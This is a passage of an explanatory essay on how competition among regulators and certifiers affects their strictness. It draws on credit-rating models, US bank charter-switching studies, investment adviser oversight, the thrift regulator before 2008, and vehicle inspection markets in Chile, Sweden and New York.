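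The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this in 2009. As Jeon and Lovo describe their model, agencies always report their honest estimates, but the published ratings are too high because issuers pick the best one. Investors are naive and make no allowance for the ratings they do not see. Agencies' estimates differ more for complex products, so issuers of those products gain more by choosing.

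Suppose a bond deserves a score of 50, and each agency's honest estimate is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60. If the issuer publishes the highest estimate it receives, the published score averages 50 with one agency, about 54 with two and about 57 with three. For a more complex bond, with estimates of 30, 50 or 70, the average with two agencies is about 59.

The same thing happens when the result is only pass or fail. If each inspector mistakenly passes one bad boiler in five, and their mistakes are independent, an owner who can try three inspectors will get a bad boiler passed almost half the time.

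*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models issuers who shop for ratings among agencies that may lie. An investment is either good and never defaults, or bad and sometimes defaults. An agency receives an imperfect signal about which it is and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied, and a lying agency loses its future profits.

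An issuer never pays for a bad rating, so an agency earns nothing by giving one honestly. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever its fee is larger than the expected loss of reputation. For example, if its signal is right nine times in ten and bad investments default half the time, a falsely good rating has a 45% chance of being exposed. With a fee of 10, the agency is then honest only if its reputation is worth at least about 22.

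In the honesty condition, e is 1 here even with only one agency, because the issuer can go without a rating. A monopoly regulator can therefore be lenient if it depends on firms that may decline to use it. Strausz's single certifier, by contrast, was honest because it had so much future business to lose.

Bolton and colleagues then compared one agency with two, judging them by the total benefit to investors, issuers and agencies. When agencies are truthful, one agency is better than two. Investors might have learned more from a second opinion, but the issuer can publish a good report and withhold a bad one, which leads trusting investors to buy too much. When agencies inflate their ratings, having one is as bad as having two. But two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates, so the ranking depends partly on which arrangement keeps agencies honest.

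In the model, a monopolist gains more from inflating ratings, because a first good rating is worth more to the issuer than a second, but it probably also has more future business to lose. When the economists replaced the model's fixed cost of a lost reputation with a second period of trading, these effects cancelled out, and the single agency was always better.

These results hold only if a substantial share of investors are trusting. If every investor were sophisticated, issuers would gain nothing by shopping. Competition can also improve conduct in markets with different incentives. The same three economists had earlier modelled banks that both sell financial products and advise customers on them. Competition made these banks less inclined to oversell, because each wanted its products to stand out from its rivals'.

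If issuers paid before the rating was known, the agency would have no reason to inflate it, because its fee would not depend on the result. Issuers in the model could still suppress bad ratings, so agencies would also have to publish every rating they produce. An agency paid in advance has less reason to work carefully, which is why Bolton and colleagues also wanted someone to oversee the agencies' methods.

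### When reputation is enough

Defenders of private certification, such as Baetjer, reply that a certifier depends on its reputation and will not risk it for a single fee if it hopes to stay in business for decades. Cole and Cooley defend a version of this view in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay, although some distortion always remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than they blame payment by issuers.

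The honesty condition shows that, with no added penalty, reputation is enough if V is at least e × c ÷ d. For the inspector whose refused clients leave 80% of the time, that is 0.8 × 10 ÷ 0.1, or 80. She has only 40, so reputation does not restrain her. An inspector with the same client and other business worth 100 would refuse. At these rates, reputation is enough only if no client is worth more than an eighth of the rest of the inspector's business. A large certifier with many small clients easily meets this condition, while a small one with a dominant client does not.

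Repeat business helps less than the reply suggests. If all the inspector's clients are likely to stay twice as long, V rises from 40 to 80, but c also rises from 10 to 20. She now expects to lose 16 by refusing and 8 by passing, so she still passes the client. Repeat business gives her more reason to be honest when the doubtful client will come only once and the others will keep returning. Strausz's producers come only once, since each sells one item and leaves the market.

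The chance of exposure matters just as much. Strausz noted that documented cases of captured certifiers are relatively rare and took this as a sign that certifiers generally resist capture, but it could also mean that false approvals seldom come to light. If the chance of exposure were one in a hundred instead of one in ten, the inspector would need other business worth 800 to stay honest. Reputation therefore deters false approvals least where the harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the approval, however serious it may be.

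These quantities also change over time. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) argued that the value of an agency's reputation depends on its fee income and on how often borrowers default, which both vary with the economy, and that ratings are less accurate in booms. If good times cut the inspector's chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.05, her threshold falls from 4 to 2. She would then pass a bad boiler even when e is 0.3, a level at which she used to refuse.

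For the threat of exposure to keep a regulator honest, exposure must also drive away its clients. Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron, but the large rating agencies remained very powerful after the 2008 financial crisis, even though many of the securities they had rated highly did badly. Jeon and Lovo describe one explanation, law professor Frank Partnoy's "regulatory license" view. For decades, US rules let banks, insurers and money market funds hold certain bonds, or hold them more cheaply, only if an officially recognised agency had rated them highly. Issuers therefore needed a high rating whether or not anyone believed it. In the honesty condition, such rules protect V from the consequences of a false approval. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove these references from their rules, though private contracts and investment guidelines still use ratings.

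An agency may inflate its ratings even if doing so would destroy its reputation. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled a monopoly agency and investors who cannot tell whether it always tells the truth or does so only when that is profitable. It earns fees for good ratings and none for bad ones, because a project with a bad rating does not go ahead. They found that reputation keeps the agency truthful only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency sometimes inflates ratings, and it always does so once its reputation is good enough. A trusted agency can charge more for a good rating, so it has more to gain from selling a false one.

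The honesty condition shows roughly why the other income matters. An inspector who passes one bad boiler risks the income from all her other clients, but an agency that turns lenient across a whole line of business risks only its income from outside that line. If the line brings in 30 of the agency's total income of 50, c is 30 and V is 20. Even if so many false approvals raised the chance of exposure to 0.5, the agency would expect to lose 10 by being lenient and, with e at 0.8, 24 by being honest.

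Concern for reputation can also distort a regulator's judgement without any pressure from clients. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by the economist Beatriz Mariano in which a rating agency wants to appear well informed but is unsure of its own assessment. If nearly everyone expects a project to succeed, the agency ignores its doubts and gives it a good rating, because that rating is the most likely to look right later.

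Some regulators care about more than money. Mahenc (2015), in *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, modelled a certifier of environmental quality that weighs its own revenue against social welfare, and found that its certificates can be honest only if it gives more weight to welfare than to revenue. A non-profit certifier or a professional with strong scruples may therefore refuse clients when the honesty condition predicts leniency. But such a regulator loses clients to less scrupulous rivals, so its market share may shrink even if it maintains its standards.

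Where reputation is not enough to keep a regulator strict, adding a penalty can be. Rating agencies long faced little threat of a penalty. Bolton and colleagues recount that US law shielded them from some liability for misstatements, and that they won most lawsuits by arguing that ratings were free speech. A penalty also works only up to the amount the regulator can pay. If the inspector facing a fine of 50 has only 20, her threshold is 6 instead of 9, and she will pass the boiler when refusing would cost her 8.

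## Choosing among public regulators: US banks and investment advisers

Unlike the private certifiers in these models, US bank regulators are government agencies that can order a bank to raise capital or declare it insolvent. But banks can still switch regulators, and economists have decades of records on those that did.

### How a bank picks its regulator

A bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, which it can get from its state's banking department or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency in the Treasury. A state-chartered bank also has a federal regulator. If the bank joins the Federal Reserve System (the Fed), the US central bank, that regulator is the Fed. Otherwise it is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

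| Charter | Member of the Fed? | Regulators | Who charges for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Yes, by law | OCC | OCC |
| State | Yes | State department and the Fed | Most state departments |
| State | No | State department and the FDIC | Most state departments |

Congress did not intend to give banks this choice. It created national charters in 1863 to help pay for the Civil War, and in 1865 it taxed state banks' notes at 10%, which drove most state banks to convert to national charters. Mullin (2019) recounts in *Shopping for Bank Regulators* that state charters recovered because customers took to cheques, which the tax did not cover.

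The OCC gets almost all of its budget from fees, and most state departments also charge fees, while the Fed and the FDIC don't charge commercial banks for supervision (Rezende 2014, *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*). A regulator that charges fees can therefore lose significant revenue when a large bank leaves. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When the bank's successor, J.P. Morgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. Both figures come from *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

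A sound bank can switch regulators without its current regulator's consent, but the new regulator must accept it, which usually takes 15 to 30 days. Managers told Rosen that they switched to gain new legal powers, cut costs or expand across the country. Chase, for example, changed its Delaware bank's regulator in 1990 so that it could sell insurance. Small banks often prefer a state banking department because its officials are nearer and, as the law professor Arthur Wilmarth told Mullin, more likely to answer the phone.

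After each inspection, examiners rate the bank on a scale known as CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Regulators treat a bank rated 1 or 2 as fundamentally sound. A bank rated 3 or worse can expect more inspections, orders to change how it operates and, often, higher fees.

### Whether the regulators really compete

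Arthur Burns, then the Fed's chairman, warned bankers in 1974 that this system encouraged a "competition in laxity". The law professors Butler and Macey replied in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System* (1988) that there was hardly any competition to worry about. They found the differences between state and federal rules "far more apparent than real". Congress can override state banking law. Banks need federal deposit insurance to compete, so the federal government can impose its rules on state banks as a condition of insuring them. Many states also have "wild card" laws that give their banks the same powers as national banks.

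Butler and Macey also argued that the comparison with company law fails because a bank can choose only between a national charter and one from the state where it operates. A bank that wants to switch needs the new regulator's approval, and they doubted that officials gained much by attracting banks.

The two professors thought real competition among regulators would have been worse. At the time, the FDIC charged all banks the same insurance rate regardless of risk. A state could attract banks by letting them take more risk, and banks across the country would share the cost of the failures. The professors would have welcomed competition if riskier banks paid higher premiums and all banks could open branches across state lines. Both reforms arrived in the 1990s.

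Their argument is strongest on written rules, which have become even more alike since 1988. But examiners also judge whether a loan is likely to go bad and whether the managers are competent, so two agencies with the same rulebook can treat the same bank differently. New York's loss of 27% of its revenue also suggests that at least some officials have a lot to lose.

### What happened to banks that switched

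Rosen identified 2,298 switches of main federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. Over a tenth of banks switched at least once. He set aside the third of switches that accompanied mergers, because merging banks with different regulators have to pick one and because mergers distort banks' accounts. He then compared the remaining switchers with similar banks that never switched, over the five years before and after the switch.

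He reasoned that if regulators were racing to the bottom, banks that switched would fail more often without earning more. If competition was useful, they would earn more without failing more often. After switching, banks' yearly profit rose on average by 0.09 percentage points relative to similar banks, about a tenth of the 0.93% of assets they had earned before. The whole gain came from switches after 1991, which raised profit by about 0.21 points. Earlier switches made no significant difference.

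The evidence on risk was mixed. Banks that switched ended up with less equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do. To see whether this led to more failures, Rosen used a statistical model of failure among banks that never switched to predict how many switchers would fail, given their condition in the year they switched. The model predicted that 1.82% would fail within five years, and 1.46% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

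One result looked worse, as banks that had switched regulators after 1991 failed more often than other banks with the same profits and equity. Rosen argued that because these banks' profits had risen after the move, they were safer than they would otherwise have been, but not yet as safe as banks that had earned such profits all along.

Rosen concluded that competition had some benefits and that there was no race to the bottom. But the evidence for safety is weak, because the gains date from years when banks rarely failed. Only 0.17% of the banks that switched between 1992 and 2001 failed within five years. Having less equity does little harm until a crisis comes. Rosen also notes that Gary Whalen found in 2002 that banks changing charters had lower returns and higher risk.

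### Examiners who want a quiet life

In *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?*, an earlier paper on 1,522 switches between 1983 and 1999, Rosen (2001) suggested why leaving its regulator might help a bank. Some examiners may want as little work and career risk as possible. A bank that changes its lending gives them new loans to assess, so they might discourage even sensible changes by lowering the bank's rating or requiring it to set aside more money for losses.

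If so, banks that are changing should be more likely to leave, even if they are becoming safer. Rosen split each bank's loans into seven types, such as home mortgages and consumer loans, and added up how much their shares had shifted over two years. The quarter of banks that had changed least were less likely than average to switch, and the quarter that had changed most were more likely. Large moves in the risk measures, up or down, also made a switch more likely. Examiners who objected only to risk would have driven away only the banks that were taking more of it.

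Profits also rose after these switches, with the average return on shareholders' equity going from 9.98% to 11.43%. But nobody observed an examiner obstructing a bank, and a bank with a new strategy may just want a regulator that knows the business. Rosen found signs of this. Banks expanding their consumer lending tended to move to the OCC, those expanding commercial lending to the Fed, and those expanding construction lending to the FDIC. Tiebout described families sorting themselves among towns in the same way. Both explanations imply that banks unable to switch regulators would lose something.

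More than a third of the switches (555 of 1,522) were between the FDIC and the Fed, so the bank kept a state charter. If neither agency charges for supervision, as Rezende reports, these switches cost the regulator no fees, and competition for fee income cannot explain them.

### Better ratings after a move

Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, studied ratings rather than profits, using examinations from 1993 to 2012. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that moved to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that stayed and half of those that moved got a better rating.

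Lenient treatment of newcomers would explain this, but so would other things. Regulators are supposed to reject weak applicants, so the banks that manage to move may be the healthier ones. A bank may also choose the regulator that judges its kind of business most favourably.

To separate these, Rezende needed something that made banks more likely to switch regulators but had nothing to do with how sound they were, so he used fees. The OCC and the states charge different amounts for banks of the same size, and the fee schedules have bends and jumps. New York's fees, for example, rose sharply at $50 million of assets, giving equally sound banks on either side of that line different reasons to leave. Because actual fees can depend on ratings, he calculated what each bank would pay based on size alone, and he separately allowed for any direct effect of size. He limited this analysis to banks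 with assets of $20 million to $500 million, whose fees are large enough to affect the decision to switch.

By this method, moving to a state charter cut a national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12% to almost zero, and moving the other way cut a state bank's chance from 14% to almost zero. Effects this large are hard to believe, and Rezende found that their size depended more on the form of his statistical model than on the fees. In a simpler comparison that did not adjust for hidden differences between the banks, the reduction was 7 to 9 percentage points. The evidence that ratings improve after a move is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they improve.

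If the new ratings were too generous, banks that had switched should fail more often than others with the same rating. Rezende found that, among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had changed charter in the previous four years failed about three times as often between 2007 and 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, those that had switched failed about 50% more often. Over a longer period, banks with the same ratings had a 0.74% yearly chance of failure if they had recently switched and 0.27% if they had not.

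When Rezende left the ratings out of that calculation, the difference between switchers and other banks was no longer statistically significant. This partly reconciles his findings with Rosen's. Banks that switch may be no more dangerous than other banks on average, but their ratings make them look safer than they are. That weakens supervision, because examiners use ratings to decide which banks to visit more often. Rezende does not argue that switching causes failure.

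A generous rating also doesn't prove that a regulator was trying to please a newcomer. The OCC gave Vineyard Bank a 2 before admitting it in 2006, and an OCC official later said the agency hadn't known about the previous regulators' actions to address the bank's problems. Silverton Bank moved from the Fed to the OCC in 2007 with a 2. The OCC kept that rating until its first full examination in June 2008, 17 months after the Fed's last one, when it gave the bank a 5. Both banks failed in 2009. The OCC may have been uninformed rather than lenient, but a bank with something to hide can benefit in either case.

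### The same bank under two examiners

Rosen and Rezende both had to account for the fact that banks choose whether to switch regulators. If banks expecting trouble tend to pick the more lenient regulator, its banks will have more bad loans, but researchers cannot tell from the records whether the regulator let the problem develop or attracted banks that already had it.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a rule that Congress introduced in 1994 to reduce paperwork. Under the rule, state and federal examiners take turns at state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow the calendar, so a bank cannot arrange to get the state examiner when it is in trouble and the federal one when it is healthy. The study compares each bank with itself. If a bank's rating tends to fall when federal examiners visit and rise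 when state examiners do, the examiners must be the cause, because the bank's health has no reason to follow their schedule.

The study covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners then reversed some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgement. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits. Some banks tidied up their accounts before federal visits, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

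Strictness seems to have been useful here. States where the gap between state and federal examiners was larger had more bank failures, and a larger share of their banks could not repay the government's crisis aid. Individual banks with a larger gap were also more likely to fail later. Agarwal and colleagues think state examiners delayed corrections that banks needed.

State departments depend on fees and the Fed and the FDIC do not, so these results fit the theory that fear of losing income makes regulators lenient. But the economists found other causes, the most important being local unemployment, which suggests that state officials were reluctant to be strict with banks when their local economy was weak. A shortage of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

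The rotation compares regulators but does not test exit, because each bank has the same two regulators throughout. The comparison is still relevant to exit, because a national bank that switches to a state charter will have the more lenient examiner about every other time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to the size of the gap in leniency between regulators there.

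### New banks that choose a strict regulator

Some founders may prefer a strict regulator because a new bank has no record to show depositors, and strict oversight might reassure them. The University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators* (2019) announced research suggesting that many boards choose a strict regulator to appear closely supervised, while expecting less oversight than the public assumes.

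*Regulatory and Governance Impacts on Bank Risk-Taking* (Schnatterly, Clark and colleagues, 2018) examined 140 banks founded between 1992 and 1998. It ranked the FDIC as the strictest regulator, followed by the Fed and then the OCC, and found that 62% of the banks had chosen the FDIC. Banks with stricter regulators had fewer loans in arrears, but their share of high-risk loans was no smaller.

The evidence that boards wanted the appearance of oversight is weak. The press release reported that the least independent boards chose the strongest regulators, but in the study a board's independence did not predict its choice. The 62% is also unsurprising, because the FDIC was the federal regulator of 59% of banks in Rosen's data for 1983 to 1999. A state charter without Fed membership is cheaper, since the OCC's fees can be more than double a state's and Fed members must buy its stock. A board that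 wanted only to save money would therefore often have ended up with the FDIC.

### Investment advisers who had no say in the move

Investment advisers recommend investments to clients and often manage their savings. The law, not the firm, determines whether an adviser answers to the SEC or to a state, mainly by how much money it manages. In January 2012, under the Dodd-Frank Act, advisers managing $25 million to $100 million moved from the SEC to state regulators. Congress wanted to free the SEC to oversee hedge funds and other private funds. The advisers' legal duty to put their clients first did not change.

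These firms could not choose their regulator before or after the move, so what happened to them is evidence about the quality of a regulator, separate from any effect of choice. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared client complaints about the transferred firms with complaints about similar firms that stayed with the SEC. The yearly complaint rate for the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40% of the usual rate.

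Complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the fewest resources, and advisers located far from the regulator drew more of them. If complaints had risen because state officials were better at drawing them out, the increase should have been largest where regulators were well staffed and close by. The increase was also larger among advisers with past complaints, greater conflicts of interest or mainly unsophisticated clients. When other advisers grew large enough to move from a state to the SEC, complaints against them fell.

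The economists acknowledge that the transfer also changed the SEC's workload, which affected the comparison group of firms that stayed, so the true effect may be larger or smaller than 30 to 40%. Even so, the results bear directly on the claim that captive firms have no incentive for quality. The advisers could not choose their regulator before or after the transfer, yet their conduct apparently worsened, most of all where the new regulator had little money and few staff. A captive firm's behaviour depends heavily on whether its regulator has the means to check it.

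### The thrift regulator and the 2008 crisis

Until 2011, another federal option was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), created in 1989 to charter and supervise savings institutions known as thrifts. Their fees were its main source of income. According to some accounts, it began as a strong regulator but turned to lax supervision to attract new firms when that income fell. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, left the OCC for the OTS. Mullin writes that the OTS let Countrywide change the terms of problem loans and put off foreclosures, which made its finances look healthier than they were.

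The OTS also oversaw IndyMac, the insurer American International Group, and Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation blamed Washington Mutual's failure largely on delays in correcting its problems, caused by inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The evidence that the OTS was lenient is strong, but the evidence that switching regulators mattered is weaker. Countrywide switched when the housing boom was already ending, so it had made most of its bad loans under other regulators.

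The OTS had poor incentives in any case, because it collected the fees while the FDIC's insurance fund paid when an insured thrift failed. The OCC and most state departments are in the same position. Such a regulator can lose fees by being strict and bears little of the cost of being lenient.

Defenders of choice reply that firms without it collapsed too. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, answered to the Financial Services Authority, the country's only bank supervisor, and still suffered a run in 2007. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks, whose main business fell under the SEC and outside the system of bank charters. The American examples fit less well, because from 2004 the SEC supervised both groups as a whole under a programme that investment banks joined voluntarily. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008 and said that voluntary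 regulation did not work.

Northern Rock shows that a regulator without rivals can miss a disaster. The OTS may still have failed because it feared losing firms, since regulators can fail for that reason as well as through inattention. Canada also has a consolidated system, but it came through the crisis relatively well. Wilmarth pointed out to Mullin that some US state officials had warned in the 2000s that something was wrong. With a single national regulator, there might have been no one in a position to do that.

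### Limits on leaving, and the system since

Colonial Bank of Alabama exposed the most obvious loophole, which was that a bank could leave its regulator before being disciplined. It changed regulators in 1997, 2003 and 2008. After finding serious problems in 2007, the OCC was preparing to lower the bank's rating and order it to change its practices, but Colonial switched to a state charter in June 2008, before the OCC had done either. Regulators closed the bank in August 2009, in one of the largest failures of the crisis.

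In July 2009 the federal agencies agreed not to consider applications to switch regulators from banks facing serious enforcement action. They also expected a bank's existing rating to carry over to its new regulator. If a bank's current regulator had rated it 3 or worse, or planned to, the new regulator was to consult the FDIC before accepting it, and also the Fed if the bank belonged to a holding company. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 wrote similar restrictions into law and abolished the OTS.

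These limits target the right banks. By stopping banks in serious trouble from switching regulators, they lower e, the chance in the honesty condition that a refused client leaves, where leniency does the most harm. A sound bank can still leave an incompetent or idle examiner. However, a bank that sees trouble coming before its examiners do can switch before the limits apply. Rezende's data end in 2012, so his results mostly describe the system before the limits took effect.

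Regulators still compete for banks. Between the financial crisis and 2019, an average of 25 banks a year moved from national to state charters, while two a year moved the other way. Tennessee advertised easy access and low fees, Texas advertised lower costs, and the OCC cut its own fees in 2019. More recently, a banking adviser quoted in Bank Director's *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* has seen as many state banks considering a national charter as national banks considering a state one.

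Founders now make this choice far less often. The researchers at Missouri drew their sample from 1,367 banks chartered in seven years, or nearly 200 a year. From 2010 to 2024, fewer than seven banks a year were chartered on average, according to Jones, Myers and Wilkinson. Bank regulators therefore now compete almost entirely for existing banks.

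## Choosing a private inspector: vehicle tests, credit ratings and food audits

Banks choose among public agencies that can close them down, but car owners, bond issuers and food manufacturers often choose among private inspectors and pay them directly. These inspectors, like the boiler inspector, can lose a client by refusing a pass. Vehicle tests give the best evidence on whether this makes inspectors lenient, because stations carry out millions of them under the same rules and researchers can use number plates to follow a car from test to test.

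A driver who chooses her own inspection station bears only part of the harm from a lenient test. If her car wrongly passes its exhaust test, she saves the cost of a repair, while people along her route breathe the fumes. Worn brakes that pass inspection endanger her as well.

### New rivals for Chile's test stations

Chile comes closest to a clean test of how competition affects vehicle inspections, because the government decides how many firms serve each town. Its transport ministry auctions concessions to run inspection stations, usually for ten years. The qualified bidder offering the lowest fee wins, and that fee becomes the maximum the station may charge. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise.

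In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied 13 local markets where the ministry let in an additional firm, mostly because the number of cars had grown. They compared the same cars at the same stations before and after the new firm opened, using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. They used markets without a new firm to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

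A new competitor in town raised a car's chance of passing at the existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points, which would not happen if stations simply applied the rules. Pass rates for the exhaust and safety tests each rose by about 5 points. About 90% of cars had passed the exhaust test before, so the rise cut failures on that test by about half. Pass rates began rising about six months before the rival opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that stations knew a rival was coming and were already building a reputation for easy passes.

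Stations became more lenient even though the ministry supervised them closely. Its officials make unannounced weekly visits and rotate between stations so that they do not form long relationships, and most stations send in their results online. Over ten years the ministry ended three concessions because stations had issued certificates without inspecting the cars. In the honesty condition, such checks raise d, the chance of exposure, and losing a concession is a large penalty, L.

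The Chilean study also examines how inspection affects the behavior of the people inspected, which most research on inspectors does not. Cars that failed one year were about 10 percentage points more likely to pass the next, so failing a test led drivers to make lasting repairs. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% where a new station opened, which is consistent with drivers no longer making those repairs once their cars stopped failing.

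The 20% figure is probably too high. It comes from 17 markets, only seven of which gained a firm, and it has a wide margin of error. Barahona and colleagues separately estimate that vehicles in Santiago, where drivers have many stations to choose from, emit 31% more than they would under a single operator. A rise of that size would add 20% to all fine-particle pollution only if vehicles caused about two thirds of it. The estimated effect on pass rates also shrinks noticeably if the model leaves out a separate time trend for each station.

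Accidents did not increase, even though stations were also passing more cars on safety. Drivers may learn from the inspection that their brakes are worn and replace them even if the car passes, because they risk crashing themselves. Mechanical faults may also cause too few accidents for the effect to be detectable.

### Sweden after its monopoly ended

Until July 2010, a state-controlled company, Bilprovning, carried out all vehicle inspections in Sweden. Parliament then opened the market, expecting lower prices, more choice and the same high standards of safety and environmental control, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). Inspection firms may set their own prices but may not do any other business, so they cannot pass a car to win repair work. The Swedish Transport Agency's *Market supervision of the vehicle inspection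 market* describes a team of six officials who visit stations, compare their results and carry out spot tests.

A study by Osmis Habte and Håkan Holm, part of Habte's 2018 doctoral thesis *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, covers all 22.5 million light-vehicle inspections from the opening of the market to August 2015. Over those five years, the number of stations grew from about 190 to 422, and the typical station's nearby rivals increased from one to four. Habte and Holm identified rivals by using the addresses of 458,405 car owners to work out how far people travel for an inspection. They then compared each station with itself over time as rivals opened nearby.

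One more rival raised a station's pass rate by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Because firms choose where to open, the economists repeated the analysis using only the part of the change in competition explained by local population, and got nearly the same result. Defining local markets differently gave estimates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Leniency may not explain all of this rise in pass rates. In Habte and Holm's model, a station profits from retesting failed cars, so a station with few rivals has a reason to fail too many. Competition would then save some drivers from an unjustified failure without harming anyone else. The study cannot distinguish this from leniency because it has no independent measurements of the cars' exhaust or brakes. In Chile, the rise in pollution points to leniency.

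### New York's crowded market

In New York State most test stations also repair cars, and the state fixes the price of a test. A customer who pays ten dollars for a test may therefore be worth thousands of dollars in later repairs, and failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to return to the station the following year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and found that each extra station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points.

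Several comparisons suggest that competition caused this effect, though one this small could easily come from differences between neighbourhoods. Some 442 stations test only vehicles belonging to their own organisation, such as a police department or university. They have no customers to lose, and having other stations nearby did not make them more lenient. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, and competition made no clear difference to those cars' pass rates either.

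A comparison of older and newer cars suggests that competition encouraged one way of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test, but that also resets the car's self-checks, which finish only after a good deal of driving. The rules let cars built from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two self-checks unfinished, and newer cars with only one, so the trick works better on older cars. The effect of competition appeared almost entirely in the older group.

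Stations that had been open for a year or less responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones. This fits the earlier prediction about a new boiler inspector with no other clients to lose. New stations also badly needed customers, since about three quarters of them closed within two years.

Bennett and colleagues do not treat their result as proof of cause, because stations choose where to open. They also measured only whether cars passed. They estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had a rival within 0.2 miles. They also estimate that the extra pollution equaled that of a million more cars on the road, but this assumes that each wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1%.

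### Why the effects differ so much

The table compares the results from Chile, Sweden and New York with an older result from California that Barahona and colleagues cite. The last column shows the rise in the pass rate divided by the share of cars that would otherwise have failed.

| Place | Change in competition | Usual pass rate | Rise, in points | Share of failures that became passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
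| Chile, exhaust test | A new firm enters the local market | 90% | 5 | 50% |
| California | At least one rival in the same nine-digit postcode | 78% | 1.8 | 8% |
| Sweden | One more rival in the local area | 71% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| New York | One more station within 0.2 miles | 93% | 0.09 | 1.3% |

Barahona and colleagues attribute the small American effects to the choice drivers already had. Once a driver can reach one lenient station, a second makes little difference. In Chile, most of the rise came when a market went from one firm to two, and later entrants had much less effect. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, they found no clear effect of competition, although exhaust readings there cluster suspiciously just below the legal limit.

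Other American evidence suggests that cheating was already common. In California, state officials failed cars more than twice as often as private stations did. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its exhaust limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Sweden fits this explanation less well. Going from no rivals to one raised a Swedish station's pass rate by only about 0.5 points, a small fraction of the Chilean effect. This may be because Swedish stations could also win customers by cutting prices or opening for longer. Chilean stations all charged the maximum allowed and could not advertise, and New York's fixed price left stations little to compete on besides service and leniency.

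### What drivers gained from competition

Competition did improve some things for drivers. Habte found that Swedish stations with more rivals had longer opening hours and were more likely to open at weekends. *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market* (Habte, 2018) uses the choices of more than 920,000 car owners to estimate that owners would pay SEK 41, or 9% of the average price, to avoid travelling an extra kilometre. Having stations closer to home after the reform was worth about SEK 100 to the average owner, more than a fifth of the price of an inspection.

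In Chile, inspections became about six and a half minutes (26%) shorter after a rival arrived, though some of that reduction may have come from less careful inspections. Official reports on dirty premises, missing signs and broken machines showed no improvement. Barahona and colleagues value the time saved at about $3 per inspection, even if all of it came from better service.

They propose that firms still compete for concessions but that only one firm win each town. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do this. They do not expect the change to raise prices much, because larger contracts in Chile have attracted more bidders and lower bids. They estimate that the benefits of testing in Santiago would rise from 3.6 to 5.9 times its cost. Swedish drivers valued having more stations nearby, which is a reason for caution, but under the Chilean proposal a single firm could still run several stations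 in the same town.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Lenient bond ratings mostly harm investors, who bear almost all the losses, not the issuer that picks and pays the agency. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's dominated the business until a smaller agency, Fitch, grew through mergers from the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

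Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average market share rose from 8% to 28% in construction but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings*, used such differences to study how the two established agencies, S&P and Moody's, behaved as Fitch grew. Where Fitch's share was higher, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest that investors demanded.

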